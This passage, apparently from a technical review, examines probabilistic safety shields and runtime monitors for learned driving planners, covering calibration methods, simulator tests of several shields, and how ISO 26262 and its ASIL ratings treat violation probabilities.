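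Ascari and colleagues assume correct rules, noise-free sensors and a ready-made set of options. They prove that each option has a unique correct value, but they don't prove how close the network's estimate is to that value. They also count an option as safe if it ends without a violation, even when every possible next option is dangerous.

*ProSh* needs no rules, but its guarantee depends on a critic that estimates the lowest achievable cost. The expected discounted cost is at most the budget plus 2Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With a collision cost of 1, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.001, the added term is 0.2. Reducing it to 0.0001 would require a critic accurate to within 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every state and action. Testers can measure the critic's errors in the states they visit, but the largest error may be in a state they have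 not visited.

In six simulated robot tasks, *ProSh* mostly kept average costs within limits of 5 or 10, with occasional small violations. This is useful for robots that accumulate many small costs, but it provides little evidence about rare collisions.

### Conformal prediction

A monitor can also put an error margin around its predictions instead of modelling traffic. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing this margin from recorded data. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes the common "split" version, in which engineers set some recordings aside for calibration. For the rule on following distance, it could work like this:

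1. The engineers take 999 recorded drives that played no part in training the predictor.
2. For each drive, they note the predictor's largest error about the gap to the vehicle ahead.
3. They sort the 999 errors and take the 990th smallest, say 3 m.
4. On the road, the monitor subtracts 3 m from each predicted gap before checking it against the required distance. If the result is too small, the monitor triggers an override.

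The margin holds on a new drive with a probability of at least 99%. If the new drive comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so it has a 99% chance of being in the first 990. This is true for any distribution of errors and requires only that the drives be exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of the 1,000 drives are equally likely.

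The 99% guarantee is an average over all drives, so the margin could still fail on 0.5% of drives in sunshine and 10% in fog. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration drives.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a car with a shield. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, point out that changing the control policy changes which states a system visits, which can break exchangeability. Installing the shield changes the policy, so if the calibration drives had no overrides, the drives with overrides come from a different distribution.

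Researchers have proposed corrections for traffic that differs from the calibration data. Judging by the citations in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), conformal monitoring of signal temporal logic dates from 2023, and a version for shifted data from 2024. One correction widens the margin, assuming that the new distribution lies within a fixed distance of the old one. Engineers have to choose that distance, and they cannot learn from the calibration data how far future traffic will drift. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more weight to recordings that resemble the new conditions. This method first needs some data from those conditions, and the weights are themselves estimates.

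### Correlated recordings

Hoeffding's inequality, the Clopper–Pearson interval and the zero-violation formula all require independent samples. If 10,000 pedestrians come from 100 crosswalks, with 100 at each, those at the same crosswalk share sight lines, traffic lights and local habits, so their behaviour is not independent. A rule of thumb from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of samples per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 pedestrians are equivalent to about 920 independent ones. The half-width of the confidence interval grows from 0.016 to 0.054, and the worst-case risk of keeping speed rises from 0.018 to 0.037.

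Video makes it easy to overcount independent observations. Ten seconds of footage of one pedestrian at ten frames a second produces 100 rows of data, but perhaps only one decision about whether to cross.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by using a simulator, which lets them draw as many samples as they like for any state and action. Nobody can sample the state "pedestrian out, car at full speed" this way on a real road. A manufacturer would probably have to simulate such states as well, and the confidence level would then apply to simulated pedestrians rather than real ones.

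### Traffic that changes or reacts

The range from 0.004 to 0.036 describes the pedestrians in the recordings. If people step out in front of a slowing car 20% of the time, the true figure for slowing cars is far outside that range. Separate counts for slowing cars would fix that, but they would not capture later changes in behaviour. Over a few years, people may learn that automated cars always give way and start to cross more boldly.

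Collecting more data before launch does not protect against a change in traffic afterwards. Suppose the true probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03 after launch. The range estimated from 10,000 recordings still contains the new value, but the range from a million recordings, 0.018 to 0.022, does not. Brorholt and colleagues explicitly assume a static environment, and the confidence levels in the other papers also apply only to the process that produced the data.

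### Events missing from the data

The adversary in an interval MDP can choose only among transitions in the model. Galesloot et al. and Brorholt et al. both assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible. Hamel-De le Court et al. note that a transition's absence from even a large sample does not prove that it is impossible. They mention the common workaround of assuming that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. With enough samples, the chance of having missed one then falls within the confidence budget.

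If every possible event has a probability of at least 0.001, several thousand recordings can be enough to justify leaving an unseen event out of the model. But suppose a child runs out from behind an ice-cream van in 1 of 100,000 encounters. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 recordings contain no such case, and the model then gives it a probability of zero unless the designer thinks to add it without help from the data. If half of these cases end in a collision, this event alone adds a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, five times a bound of 10⁻⁶.

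### Imperfect perception

A shield also needs the car's current state as an input. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the perception system returns a set of possible states, and conformal prediction makes the set large enough to include the true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set. For example, if the kerb is empty in some of those states but not in others, the car slows down.

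Because this again depends on exchangeability, Scarbro and Mangal instead estimate how often perception gives each report in each true state. These rates do not change when the car visits some states more often than before. They use a partially observable MDP, in which the car receives only these reports and maintains a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. The rates are estimated as ranges, so many beliefs fit the same reports. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable with at least a set probability under every one of these beliefs.

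Suppose perception misses 10 out of 1,000 people standing at the kerb. The estimated miss rate is 0.01, and the 99% Clopper–Pearson interval goes up to about 0.021. Suppose also that 10% of kerbs are occupied and that perception reports an empty kerb correctly 99% of the time. The probability that somebody is at a kerb reported as empty is then 0.0011 with the estimate and 0.0024 with the upper limit. If keeping speed is acceptable only at an empty kerb, and the shield requires a probability of at least 0.998 that the action is acceptable, the action passes with the estimate (0.9989) but fails with the upper limit (0.9976).

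Scarbro and Mangal assume that the rest of the model is exact. Their method with a full guarantee does not scale to their largest models, and the faster variant, which samples beliefs, lacks the same guarantee. Fog or a new camera can change the miss rate, and the ranges protect against this only if they are wide enough to contain the new rate.

The model also assumes that, given the true state, perception errors are independent from one step to the next. After a second "empty" report, a tenth of a second later, the calculated probability that somebody is at the kerb drops from 0.0011 to about 0.00001. But if a parked van hid the person in the first frame, it very likely hides them in the second, and the probability should have stayed close to 0.0011.

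## Tests of shields in driving simulators and on vehicle software

A shield's risk estimates are only as accurate as its models of the car, the other road users and the sensors. A driving simulator is a reasonable first test because its vehicle and pedestrians do not follow those models exactly. Published driving tests are still small and nearly all simulated, and some omit the collision counts that an assessor would probably look for first.

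### Automated valet parking

Cano Córdoba built his parking-lot shield for FOCETA, an EU-funded project in which several partners developed a car that parks itself. One program computes a path through the parking lot, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning works the pedals and the steering wheel to follow it. The shield is responsible for avoiding pedestrians, and it can change only the speed the controller chooses.

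The shield's model of the car comes from a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a real vehicle called the Simrod. Cano Córdoba could use the twin only as a black box, so he set a speed and a pedal position, ran it for one time step and recorded the result. He did this 100 times for each combination of 11 reference speeds and 7 pedal settings, or 7,700 times in total, with small random variations in speed and pedal position. He used the share of the 100 runs that ended in each speed cell as the transition probability. An outcome with a true probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of never appearing in 100 runs, in which case the model gives it a probability of zero. The model also has no variation in the distance covered in a step, because he fitted a single value for each speed and pedal setting.

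He checked the model on the same data he used to build it, showing that the change in speed correlates strongly with the pedal setting, and the distance covered with the speed. A high correlation does not measure how often the car stops later than predicted, which is what matters for a collision.

The pedestrian model, which draws a new random velocity at every step, is cruder. Adults in it average about 2.5 m/s, closer to jogging than walking, and children about 3.8 m/s, so the model exaggerates how far people move in a single step.

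Cano Córdoba generated 20 scenes in the commercial simulator Prescan, each 20 seconds long, with random starting positions and velocities for the pedestrians. He ran every scene with the shield alone, with only an automatic emergency brake that reacts to the expected time to collision, and with both, giving the emergency brake priority. The 60 runs total 20 minutes of simulated driving.

| Average over 20 scenes | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
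|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake active (% of time) | 19 | 8 | – |
| Distance to pedestrian (m) | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.07 |
| Time to collision (s) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Jerk, the change in acceleration (m/s³) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Distance to goal (m) | 13.2 | 14.2 | 12.8 |

The shield cut the use of the emergency brake by more than half, a large enough difference to be convincing even with 20 scenes. The evidence for a smoother ride is weaker, because jerk varied so much between scenes that the drop from 1.00 to 0.65 is only about 1.5 standard errors. A scene-by-scene comparison might give a clearer answer. The two systems together used the brake pedal most and left the car furthest from its goal, which Cano Córdoba takes as a sign of excessive caution. A manufacturer should probably look at the combined results first, since many new cars already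 have an emergency brake.

Cano Córdoba does not report the number of collisions, reasoning that every scene would end in one unless a safety system intervened. He also did no runs without any safety system, and he does not state the threshold λ or the horizon he used. Readers therefore cannot compare the shield's computed risk with what happened. Even if none of the 20 shield-only runs ended in a collision, this would show with 95% confidence only that the collision probability in such scenes is below about 14%.

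### A shield with delayed observations

All of this assumes that the shield receives the current positions. In practice, sensing and processing take time, and a car at 20 m/s covers 10 m in half a second. In the same thesis, Cano Córdoba adapts the classical shield, which permits no risk at all, to data that arrive a known number of steps late. The shield has a record of the commands it has sent since the last observation, but other road users may have done anything the model allows. A program works out the permitted actions in advance:

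1. It computes the permitted actions for every state as if there were no delay.
2. For a delay of one step, it takes an old state and the command already sent, and lists every state that could have resulted. It permits only the actions that are safe in all of them.
3. For a delay of two steps, it does the same again, using the result for one step. It continues like this up to the longest delay.
4. At each stage, it removes actions that could leave the car with nothing permitted later.

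Each extra step of delay multiplies the number of command histories by the number of actions. With three actions (accelerate, coast and brake), the computing time grew by a factor of about 3.5 per step once the delay was longer than one step:

| Delay | Intersection | Crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 13 s | 9 s |
| 1.0 s | 48 s | 34 s |
| 1.5 s | 167 s | 119 s |

These calculations run before the drive, so even three minutes is acceptable for one fixed layout. That would be less acceptable for a car that reaches a new junction every minute.

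Cano Córdoba tested these shields in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. He used CARLA's own driving program, modified to drive more recklessly, rather than a learned planner. In one scenario, two cars approach an intersection without traffic lights, and the other car may brake or accelerate freely. With no delay, the shield braked continuously until the car was out of danger. With longer delays, it intervened earlier and for longer. It also switched on and off repeatedly, because it guarded against the worst the other car could do and that car usually did something milder.

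The shields prevented every collision at the intersection, in a number of scenarios that he does not specify. At the crosswalk, a state is unsafe only if the car is moving faster than 2 m/s, is within 5 m of the pedestrian, and is further from the crosswalk than the pedestrian is. A car that touches somebody at 7 km/h therefore does not violate the specification. At the intersection, the printed definition makes a state unsafe whenever both cars are equally far from the crossing, even if both are 80 m away. This is probably shorthand, but it would need correcting in a safety case.

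Choosing replacement actions that keep the car many steps away from any unsafe state does not guarantee protection against delay. Cano Córdoba proves this by constructing games in which a delayed shield has no safe choice even though danger is arbitrarily many steps away. In the simplest of these games, the traffic makes one of two hidden moves early on, and the action that is safe after one is disastrous after the other. The shield has to act before it can learn which move the traffic made.

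He concludes that the method is not ready for use with today's technology, partly because the shield's behaviour is undefined once the world departs from the model. In his crosswalk scenario, this would happen if a pedestrian ran at 3 m/s, because the model allows only 1 m per half second (2 m/s).

### Shields on learned driving planners

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) puts a temporal-logic shield on a learned planner, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. About once a second, the model receives a front-camera image and outputs one of four commands: accelerate, coast, brake or emergency stop. A search program fitted the shield's specification, written in signal temporal logic, to recorded human driving, using artificially worsened copies of the recordings as examples of bad driving. The specification's rules include stopping at red lights, keeping minimum clearances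 and obeying speed limits.

The shield predicts a few steps ahead for each command. If the planner's command would break the specification and another road user is close, the shield substitutes the command with the highest robustness score. On Bench2Drive, a set of driving tests in CARLA, the results were:

| | No shield | Strictest shield |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 14 | 4 |
| Red-light violations | 13 | 3 |
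| Completed routes | 32 | 30 |
| Commands replaced | 0 | 7,784 |

The cost in completed routes was small. The shield replaced hundreds of commands for every collision it prevented, although many of those replacements presumably belong to the same few episodes. Nukapotula and colleagues also tried five versions that gave some weight to the planner's own preference. These had 5, 5, 9, 4 and 9 collisions, with no clear trend, so a difference of a few collisions is probably chance. All of them did better than the planner alone. (The "total infractions" in the same results are harder to interpret, since without a shield the total is 20, fewer than the collisions and red-light violations added together.)

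This shield uses robustness scores, so there is no violation probability to compare with the four remaining collisions. In a separate test with indoor robots, ignoring the planner's preference reduced the success rate of a planner with memory by 4.3 percentage points, because the overrides put it in situations that never occurred during its training. This side effect may also matter for other learned planners.

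Ascari and colleagues tested the most recent probabilistic shield in this line of work on a simpler task, using two grid maps. On the larger map, they report that a planner with a shield that learned alongside it committed 87% fewer violations than the same type of planner without a shield, averaged over ten training runs. The planner observes only its own grid position and whether it is school time, so the task hardly tests whether a shield can cope with people who change their minds.

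Engineers can also generate the shield from traffic rules written in linear temporal logic. *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025) demonstrates such a filter, which users extend by adding a rule instead of rewriting code. The demonstration is a simple simulation, so it provides little evidence of how the filter would handle dense traffic.

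### How early a monitor can warn

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard, the monitor that uses counters for deadlines, on Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written control logic. They measured how long before a violation ProbGuard raised an alarm, but not whether an intervention then prevented the violation. They used seven scenarios that end in a traffic violation or a collision, and learned a Markov chain for each from 30 recorded runs.

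The monitor raises an alarm when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. A higher θ is therefore stricter. The warning times, in seconds, were:

| Rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Emergency stop at a red light, scenario 2 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Emergency stop at a red light, scenario 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
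| Emergency stop at a red light, scenario 5 | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| No collision, scenario 3 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| No collision, scenario 6 | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *False alarms on safe drives* | *0%* | *75%* | *100%* |

The monitor detected every violation in advance, but at the threshold that gave 38.66 seconds of warning before a collision, it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. The only setting without false alarms was θ = 0.3, which allows a violation probability of up to 70%. A shield that required an avoidance probability of 0.995 would be far stricter than any of these settings and, with this model, would presumably intervene on nearly every drive.

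At θ = 0.3, some warnings are too short to use. A car at 18 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² takes about 0.6 seconds to stop, so a warning of 0.34 seconds is not enough. The monitor also needs about 0.1 seconds for each check, ten times as long as the shortest warning. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because the monitor can run less often than the control software, for instance every 0.5 to 1 second. That seems right for violations that build slowly, but a check once a second could easily come too late for the three shortest warnings.

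The ProbGuard paper compares its monitor with REDriver, an earlier monitor based on robustness scores. At its least strict setting, REDriver gave no advance warning in three of the seven scenarios. In the two collision scenarios, its longest warning times were 0.77 and 1.71 seconds. ProbGuard's were much longer at strict thresholds, but slightly shorter in scenario 3 at θ = 0.3. A fair comparison would set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate, but false-alarm rates are published only for ProbGuard.

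Wang and colleagues deliberately used 30 runs per scenario to test whether the monitor is useful with little data. They calculate that estimating the true probability to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take between 185 and 1,016 runs, assuming that any transition missing from the data is impossible. Without this assumption, the number of runs becomes impractical, because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time and the informative transitions are very rare. An error of 0.1 may be tolerable for a warning light, but it is too large for a bound of 0.0001, which is a thousand times smaller.

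### Whether the car does what the shield orders

A shield also relies on the control software to execute its commands. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) examined this software in Autoware, an open-source driving system used on real vehicles. The controller receives a trajectory as a series of points, each with a speed, and computes steering and acceleration.

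Autoware's controller is too complicated to prove correct directly, so Ishii first used the proof assistant KeYmaera X to prove two properties of a simplified vehicle heading for a target point. Under certain conditions, the vehicle stays within a narrow band around an arc to the target and has a suitable speed if it arrives. There is also always some sequence of commands that gets it to the target. Ishii then recorded Autoware in simulation and checked whether the conditions of the proof held at each step.

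The recordings came from 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, each on a simple simulator and on AWSIM, which models the vehicle's physics in more detail. Ishii cut them into segments, each lasting until the car reached or missed its target point. With a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the results were:

| Share of segments | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
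| Conditions held, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Conditions held, target missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Conditions broken later, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Conditions broken later, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Conditions not met at the start | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The zeros are encouraging because they cover more than 2,000 segments on the simple simulator and about 1,500 on AWSIM. But they are an experimental result, since the proof shows only that some sequence of commands reaches the target, not that Autoware's controller finds one. The segments also overlap, so they provide less information than the same number of independent segments would.

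On AWSIM, almost a quarter of the segments violated the proof's conditions in some way. Some violations came from accelerations of up to 2.5 m/s², above the proof's limit of 1.5. Another 19 tasks on AWSIM and 7 on the simple simulator produced no recordings because planning or control had failed. Ishii leaves these out of the percentages, which is reasonable for judging the monitor but would be too generous for judging the vehicle. An earlier version, which he had to correct, counted 41 AWSIM tasks as failures, presumably because of a fault in the software that ran the experiments.

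Neither property mentions other road users, so a car that follows its trajectory exactly can still hit a pedestrian. The size of the errors is the useful result for a shield, because a designer who assumes that the car ends up exactly where the shield sends it should add a margin of at least 0.2 to 0.4 m and 0.8 m/s. The monitor currently works on recordings. It could in principle trigger a fallback action whenever the conditions fail, but Ishii leaves enforcement to future work.

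### Checking a computed bound in simulation

None of these driving tests compares an observed violation rate with a bound the shield was supposed to meet. Heck and colleagues made such a comparison, but by calculation on the same small models they used to build their shields. This checks the mathematics and the software, but not whether the model resembles traffic.

The number of runs needed to compare a planner with and without a shield depends on how often the planner fails. In *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a learned planner without a shield complied with the rules at crosswalks and roundabouts only about 81% of the time. If a shielded version complied 20 times in a row, this would be good evidence of an improvement, since the original planner would have only about a 1.5% chance of doing the same. *SafeDrive* (2026) describes a much safer planner, with 61 collisions in 12,146 test cases, or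 0.5%. Even without a shield, this planner would complete 20 cases without a collision about 90% of the time.

Scenes designed to provoke a collision, like those in the parking lot, make better use of a small number of runs, but they only give the probability of a collision once a dangerous situation has arisen. To calculate the risk per drive, the manufacturer also needs to know how often such situations arise, which cannot be determined from simulation alone.

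The computing time needed for these tests is manageable. Testing a bound of 0.0001 requires 30,000 collision-free crosswalk encounters. At 20 seconds each, they add up to 167 hours of simulated driving, which ten computers could finish in a day even if the simulation ran no faster than real time. At that speed, testing a bound of one in a million would take a hundred computers about a week.

Deciding how the simulated pedestrians should behave is harder. Runs that use the shield's own pedestrian model mostly test for software errors, while a failure in runs that use a different model could come from either model. Comparing the pedestrian model with recordings of real people first would take less work, because walking is common. An afternoon of filming in a parking lot would probably be enough to show that the adults in Cano Córdoba's model move too fast.

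## What ISO 26262 accepts as evidence

Simulator runs and recordings of pedestrians can show whether a shield's risk figures are accurate, but an ISO 26262 assessor starts with a list of malfunctions and the harm each could cause. Developers then document every stage in the hazard analysis, the requirements, the design and the test reports. Reviewers check whether each document provides what the standard's vocabulary calls "sufficient and convincing evidence" of its contribution to functional safety. Some documents contain probabilities, but the standard's numerical targets apply to hardware.

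### From a hazard to an ASIL

Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, worked through the hazard analysis for the US road safety agency NHTSA. They listed 48 driving situations, which differ in speed, road type, driver manoeuvre and whether pedestrians are present. For each hazard in each situation, the analyst rates three things:

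- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with uncertain survival, or death).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability). It rates how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Becker and colleagues use E4 for situations that take up more than 10% of operating time.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). It rates the chance that the people involved can still avoid the harm.

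The analyst then looks up the ASIL. For the highest severity, S3, the table reads:

| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 | A | B | C | D |

QM (quality management) means that ordinary quality processes are enough. In the full table, the result is ASIL D if the three class numbers add up to 10, and each point less lowers it by one level. A hazard gets the highest ASIL that it reaches in any situation.

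Suppose a programming error makes the control software drop the brake command while a pedestrian is on the crosswalk. At city speeds, the severity is S3. A city car may well spend more than 10% of its time near people who are crossing or about to cross, which makes the exposure E4. If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, an analyst might rate controllability C2, which gives ASIL C. Without a driver, controllability is C3 and the result is ASIL D. For a driverless car that rarely leaves the motorway, the exposure might be E2, and the same error would rate only ASIL B.

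The rating does not include how often the software drops brake commands. The 0.02 probability that a pedestrian steps out is not the exposure, but an analyst could include it in the exposure by defining the situation as "a pedestrian steps out directly in front of the car". This narrower situation is rarer, so it could receive a lower ASIL. An assessor should therefore check how finely the analyst has divided the situations.

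### Controllability when nobody is driving

Becker and colleagues show that the ASIL can depend on the driver. If the lane-centring system steers too little and the car drifts out of its lane, the hazard is rated ASIL B with an engaged driver. It is rated ASIL D if the driver has stopped paying attention or the automation doesn't need a driver. Steering too much is rated ASIL D in every case.

Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability at automation Levels 4 and 5, where the vehicle never relies on a human to take over and may have no steering wheel or pedals. They therefore assumed C3 throughout. The definition they quote covers the reactions of all "persons involved", including people near the vehicle, so a pedestrian who jumps back would count in principle, but it would be optimistic to rate a crosswalk collision as controllable for that reason.

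With controllability fixed at C3, any malfunction that could kill somebody in a common situation is ASIL D. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, June 2026) proposes keeping controllability and adding two measures for driverless vehicles, which would provide evidence about the vehicle's own fallback and about the people around it. Three of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

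*Transferability* is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a fallback and reach a safe state before a fault can cause harm. The classes run from T0, a seamless transition with full redundancy, to T3, no achievable fallback. For a stated type of fault and driving conditions, the developer estimates how often the fallback succeeds and bases the class on the estimate's lower confidence bound. Shinde and colleagues also compare the class the design was meant to achieve with the class the evidence supports. The two will differ if, for example, a car is designed to pull onto the hard shoulder but the shoulder is often blocked. If the evidence falls two or more classes short, the claim is invalid unless the developer changes the design or restricts where the car may drive.

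*Predictability* is how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's behaviour before they have to commit to their own. The developer measures how typical the vehicle's motion is for its context, how early its intended motion becomes clear, whether its signals match its motion, and how often it brakes or jerks without a visible reason. The worst of the four results determines the class, from P0 to P3. A shield that repeatedly switches on and off, as Cano Córdoba's did with delayed observations, could rate poorly on predictability even if it prevents every collision.

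Shinde and colleagues combine the two by taking the number of the T class and adding nothing for P0 or P1, one for P2 and two for P3. The total is capped at 3. If a car at a crosswalk has a reliable but limited fallback (T1) and somewhat confusing behaviour (P2), it gets C2. With S3 and E4, that corresponds to ASIL C instead of D.

It is less clear whether the lower rating would count. Shinde and colleagues describe the result as supplementary evidence that leaves the official ASIL procedure unchanged, but they also want it to inform the choice of C class. An analyst who accepts C2 would end up at ASIL C. They rule out counting the same fallback twice, so a manufacturer that relies on the shield's emergency braking to argue for C2 cannot normally also present that braking as the safety measure that meets the resulting ASIL. For a shield, it seems cleaner to leave controllability at C3 and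 claim the braking as a safety measure, especially as Shinde and colleagues call their combination rule illustrative.

### Numerical targets for hardware

ISO 26262 defines a random hardware failure as one that can occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element and that follows a probability distribution, according to *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014). Engineers cannot eliminate such failures, because all electronics fail eventually. They can limit the rate and make sure that the vehicle detects most of the dangerous ones. The chip maker Texas Instruments (2020) lists the targets:

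| | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | at most 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | at most 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | at most 10 FIT |

One FIT ("failure in time") is one failure in a billion hours, so the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the same failure rates for all three levels.

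If a brake controller's components have a combined failure rate of 500 FIT, ASIL D allows at most 1% of this, or 5 FIT, to come from faults that can violate the safety goal on their own and that no mechanism catches. At most 10% of the remaining 495 FIT may come from latent faults, such as a defect in a fault-detection circuit. These go unnoticed and do no harm until a second fault occurs.

The failure-rate target limits how often hardware faults, alone or in combination, may violate the safety goal, and designers divide it among components. In an example from *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, a control unit rated at 3 FIT leaves 7 FIT of a 10 FIT target for the other hardware. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, 10 FIT would mean about one violation every 100 days across the fleet.

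Even these figures are simplified, since they usually assume a constant failure rate. Hardware fails more often when it is new and again when it wears out, so *SISSA* (2024), which monitors vehicle hardware through its network traffic, does not assume a constant rate. But manufacturers can at least observe how often a part fails, because they make it in large numbers.

The hardware analysis can use the same kind of software as a shield, a probabilistic model checker. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) starts from diagrams that show which combinations and sequences of failures disable a driving function. It adds failure models for the hardware and uses a model checker to compute the resulting probabilities for several ways of assigning functions to hardware. The paper justifies this on the grounds that ISO 26262 requires metrics precise enough to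 distinguish between such designs. An assessor therefore has no reason to reject a shield's probability merely because it comes from a model checker. However, a shield's probability is computed from how pedestrians tend to behave rather than from the failure rates of electronic parts.

### Prescribed methods for software

ISO 26262 treats programming errors as systematic faults, which don't come from wear or chance, and sets no acceptable rate for them. For example, if the control software drops the brake command when two messages arrive in the same millisecond, it will do so every time, in every car with that version. *SISSA* notes that systematic failures are typically hard to quantify with probabilistic methods under the standard.

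ISO 26262 requires developers to show that they worked carefully enough. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe the underlying principle as the idea that adequate rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failures to an acceptable level. They count 83 methods in the software part of the standard, including coding guidelines, design reviews, several types of tests and measures of how much of the code the tests run.

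The ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each method. For example, the 2011 edition highly recommends graceful degradation (continuing with reduced functions after a fault) for ASIL C and D, but independent parallel redundancy only for ASIL D.

For the dropped brake command, the safety goal might be to avoid losing braking while the car is driving itself. Developers derive a software requirement from this goal, such as forwarding every brake command within 20 milliseconds, and the requirement inherits ASIL D. They trace the requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. If a test fails, they find the cause and correct it. None of these steps involves estimating the probability that a command gets lost.

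### Why a violation probability fits neither category

The risk of 0.0001 for slowing down at the crosswalk is a probability, like a hardware failure rate, but it describes a scene in which a pedestrian steps out while the sensors, chip and brakes all work.

The ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour applies only to hardware failures, so it is not comparable to the collision risk even after converting the units. A car that passes ten such crosswalks an hour has a collision risk of about 0.001 per hour, 100,000 times the limit, but this does not mean it has failed ASIL D. Likewise, using a shield to bring the risk below 10⁻⁸ would not show that the car meets the limit.

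The 0.0001 does not describe a systematic fault either. It is the lowest risk that any way of driving can achieve in the model once the car has slowed, so there is no error for a developer to correct. By contrast, if a planner always keeps its speed when a van half hides the pedestrian, a developer could try to remove that repeatable behaviour. A violation probability for the whole drive would combine the planner's repeatable mistakes with the frequency of vans and the unpredictability of pedestrians, and an assessor could not work out each one's contribution from the total.

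What the figure describes is the nominal performance of a working system, which ISO leaves outside the scope of ISO 26262.

The shield's calculation also assumes that there are no faults. If a memory fault corrupts the table of risks, the shield may allow actions that it should block, which would raise the true risk above 0.0001. The hardware metrics and software methods are evidence that such faults are rare or that the developers have removed them. Because the violation probability depends on this assumption, a safety case needs that evidence however small the probability is.

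### Methods that do not work for machine learning

A manufacturer could try to treat the learned planner as ordinary software and apply the prescribed methods to it. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how far this would work under the standard's 2011 edition. They sorted its 34 techniques for individual software units by whether they apply to a trained model as they stand, apply after some adaptation, or do not apply.

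About 40% of the techniques did not apply. One of these forbids using the same variable name for several purposes, which is irrelevant to a network of numerical weights. A walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together, would need adaptation because people cannot follow the weights as they would code. Fault injection works, since a tester can break connections in the network or change weights at random. Many of the highly recommended techniques apply directly, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where they matter less.

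A rule about variable names matters little if it can't be applied to a learned component. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should state the purpose of each technique, such as making the implementation easier to understand, and let developers choose the means. They see a more serious problem with training data, because ISO 26262 assumes that a component has a complete specification against which developers can check each refinement. A training set contains only examples, and nothing guarantees that they represent all the situations the car will meet.

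In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing depends on a specification and on readable software. They gave each highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one and averaged over the four ASILs. The remaining shares were:

| | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but readable software | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but unreadable software | 26% | 97% |

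More of the methods in the table are available for a learned planner than for perception. Salay and Czarnecki ask how pedestrian recognition could be specified, and there is no good answer. A planner that receives a list of objects can be at least partly specified, because "never collide" and "stop at a red light" can be written in temporal logic. That puts it closer to the second row, with nearly all of the testing methods available and about a quarter of the verification methods. A shield can have both a specification and readable code. One of the 2017 recommendations resembles a shield, since it would restrict a learned component to choosing among behaviours already known to be safe.

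High test coverage is also weaker evidence for a neural network than for ordinary code. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, point out that a typical network executes almost the same program steps for every input, so a single random test can exercise most of the code and reveal very little about the behaviour. They expect measures within the learned component alone to reach roughly the QM level or a first level of safety integrity. For anything more critical, they rely on the architecture, for instance by pairing the learned component with a conventional one that checks it.

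### What ISO/PAS 8800 added

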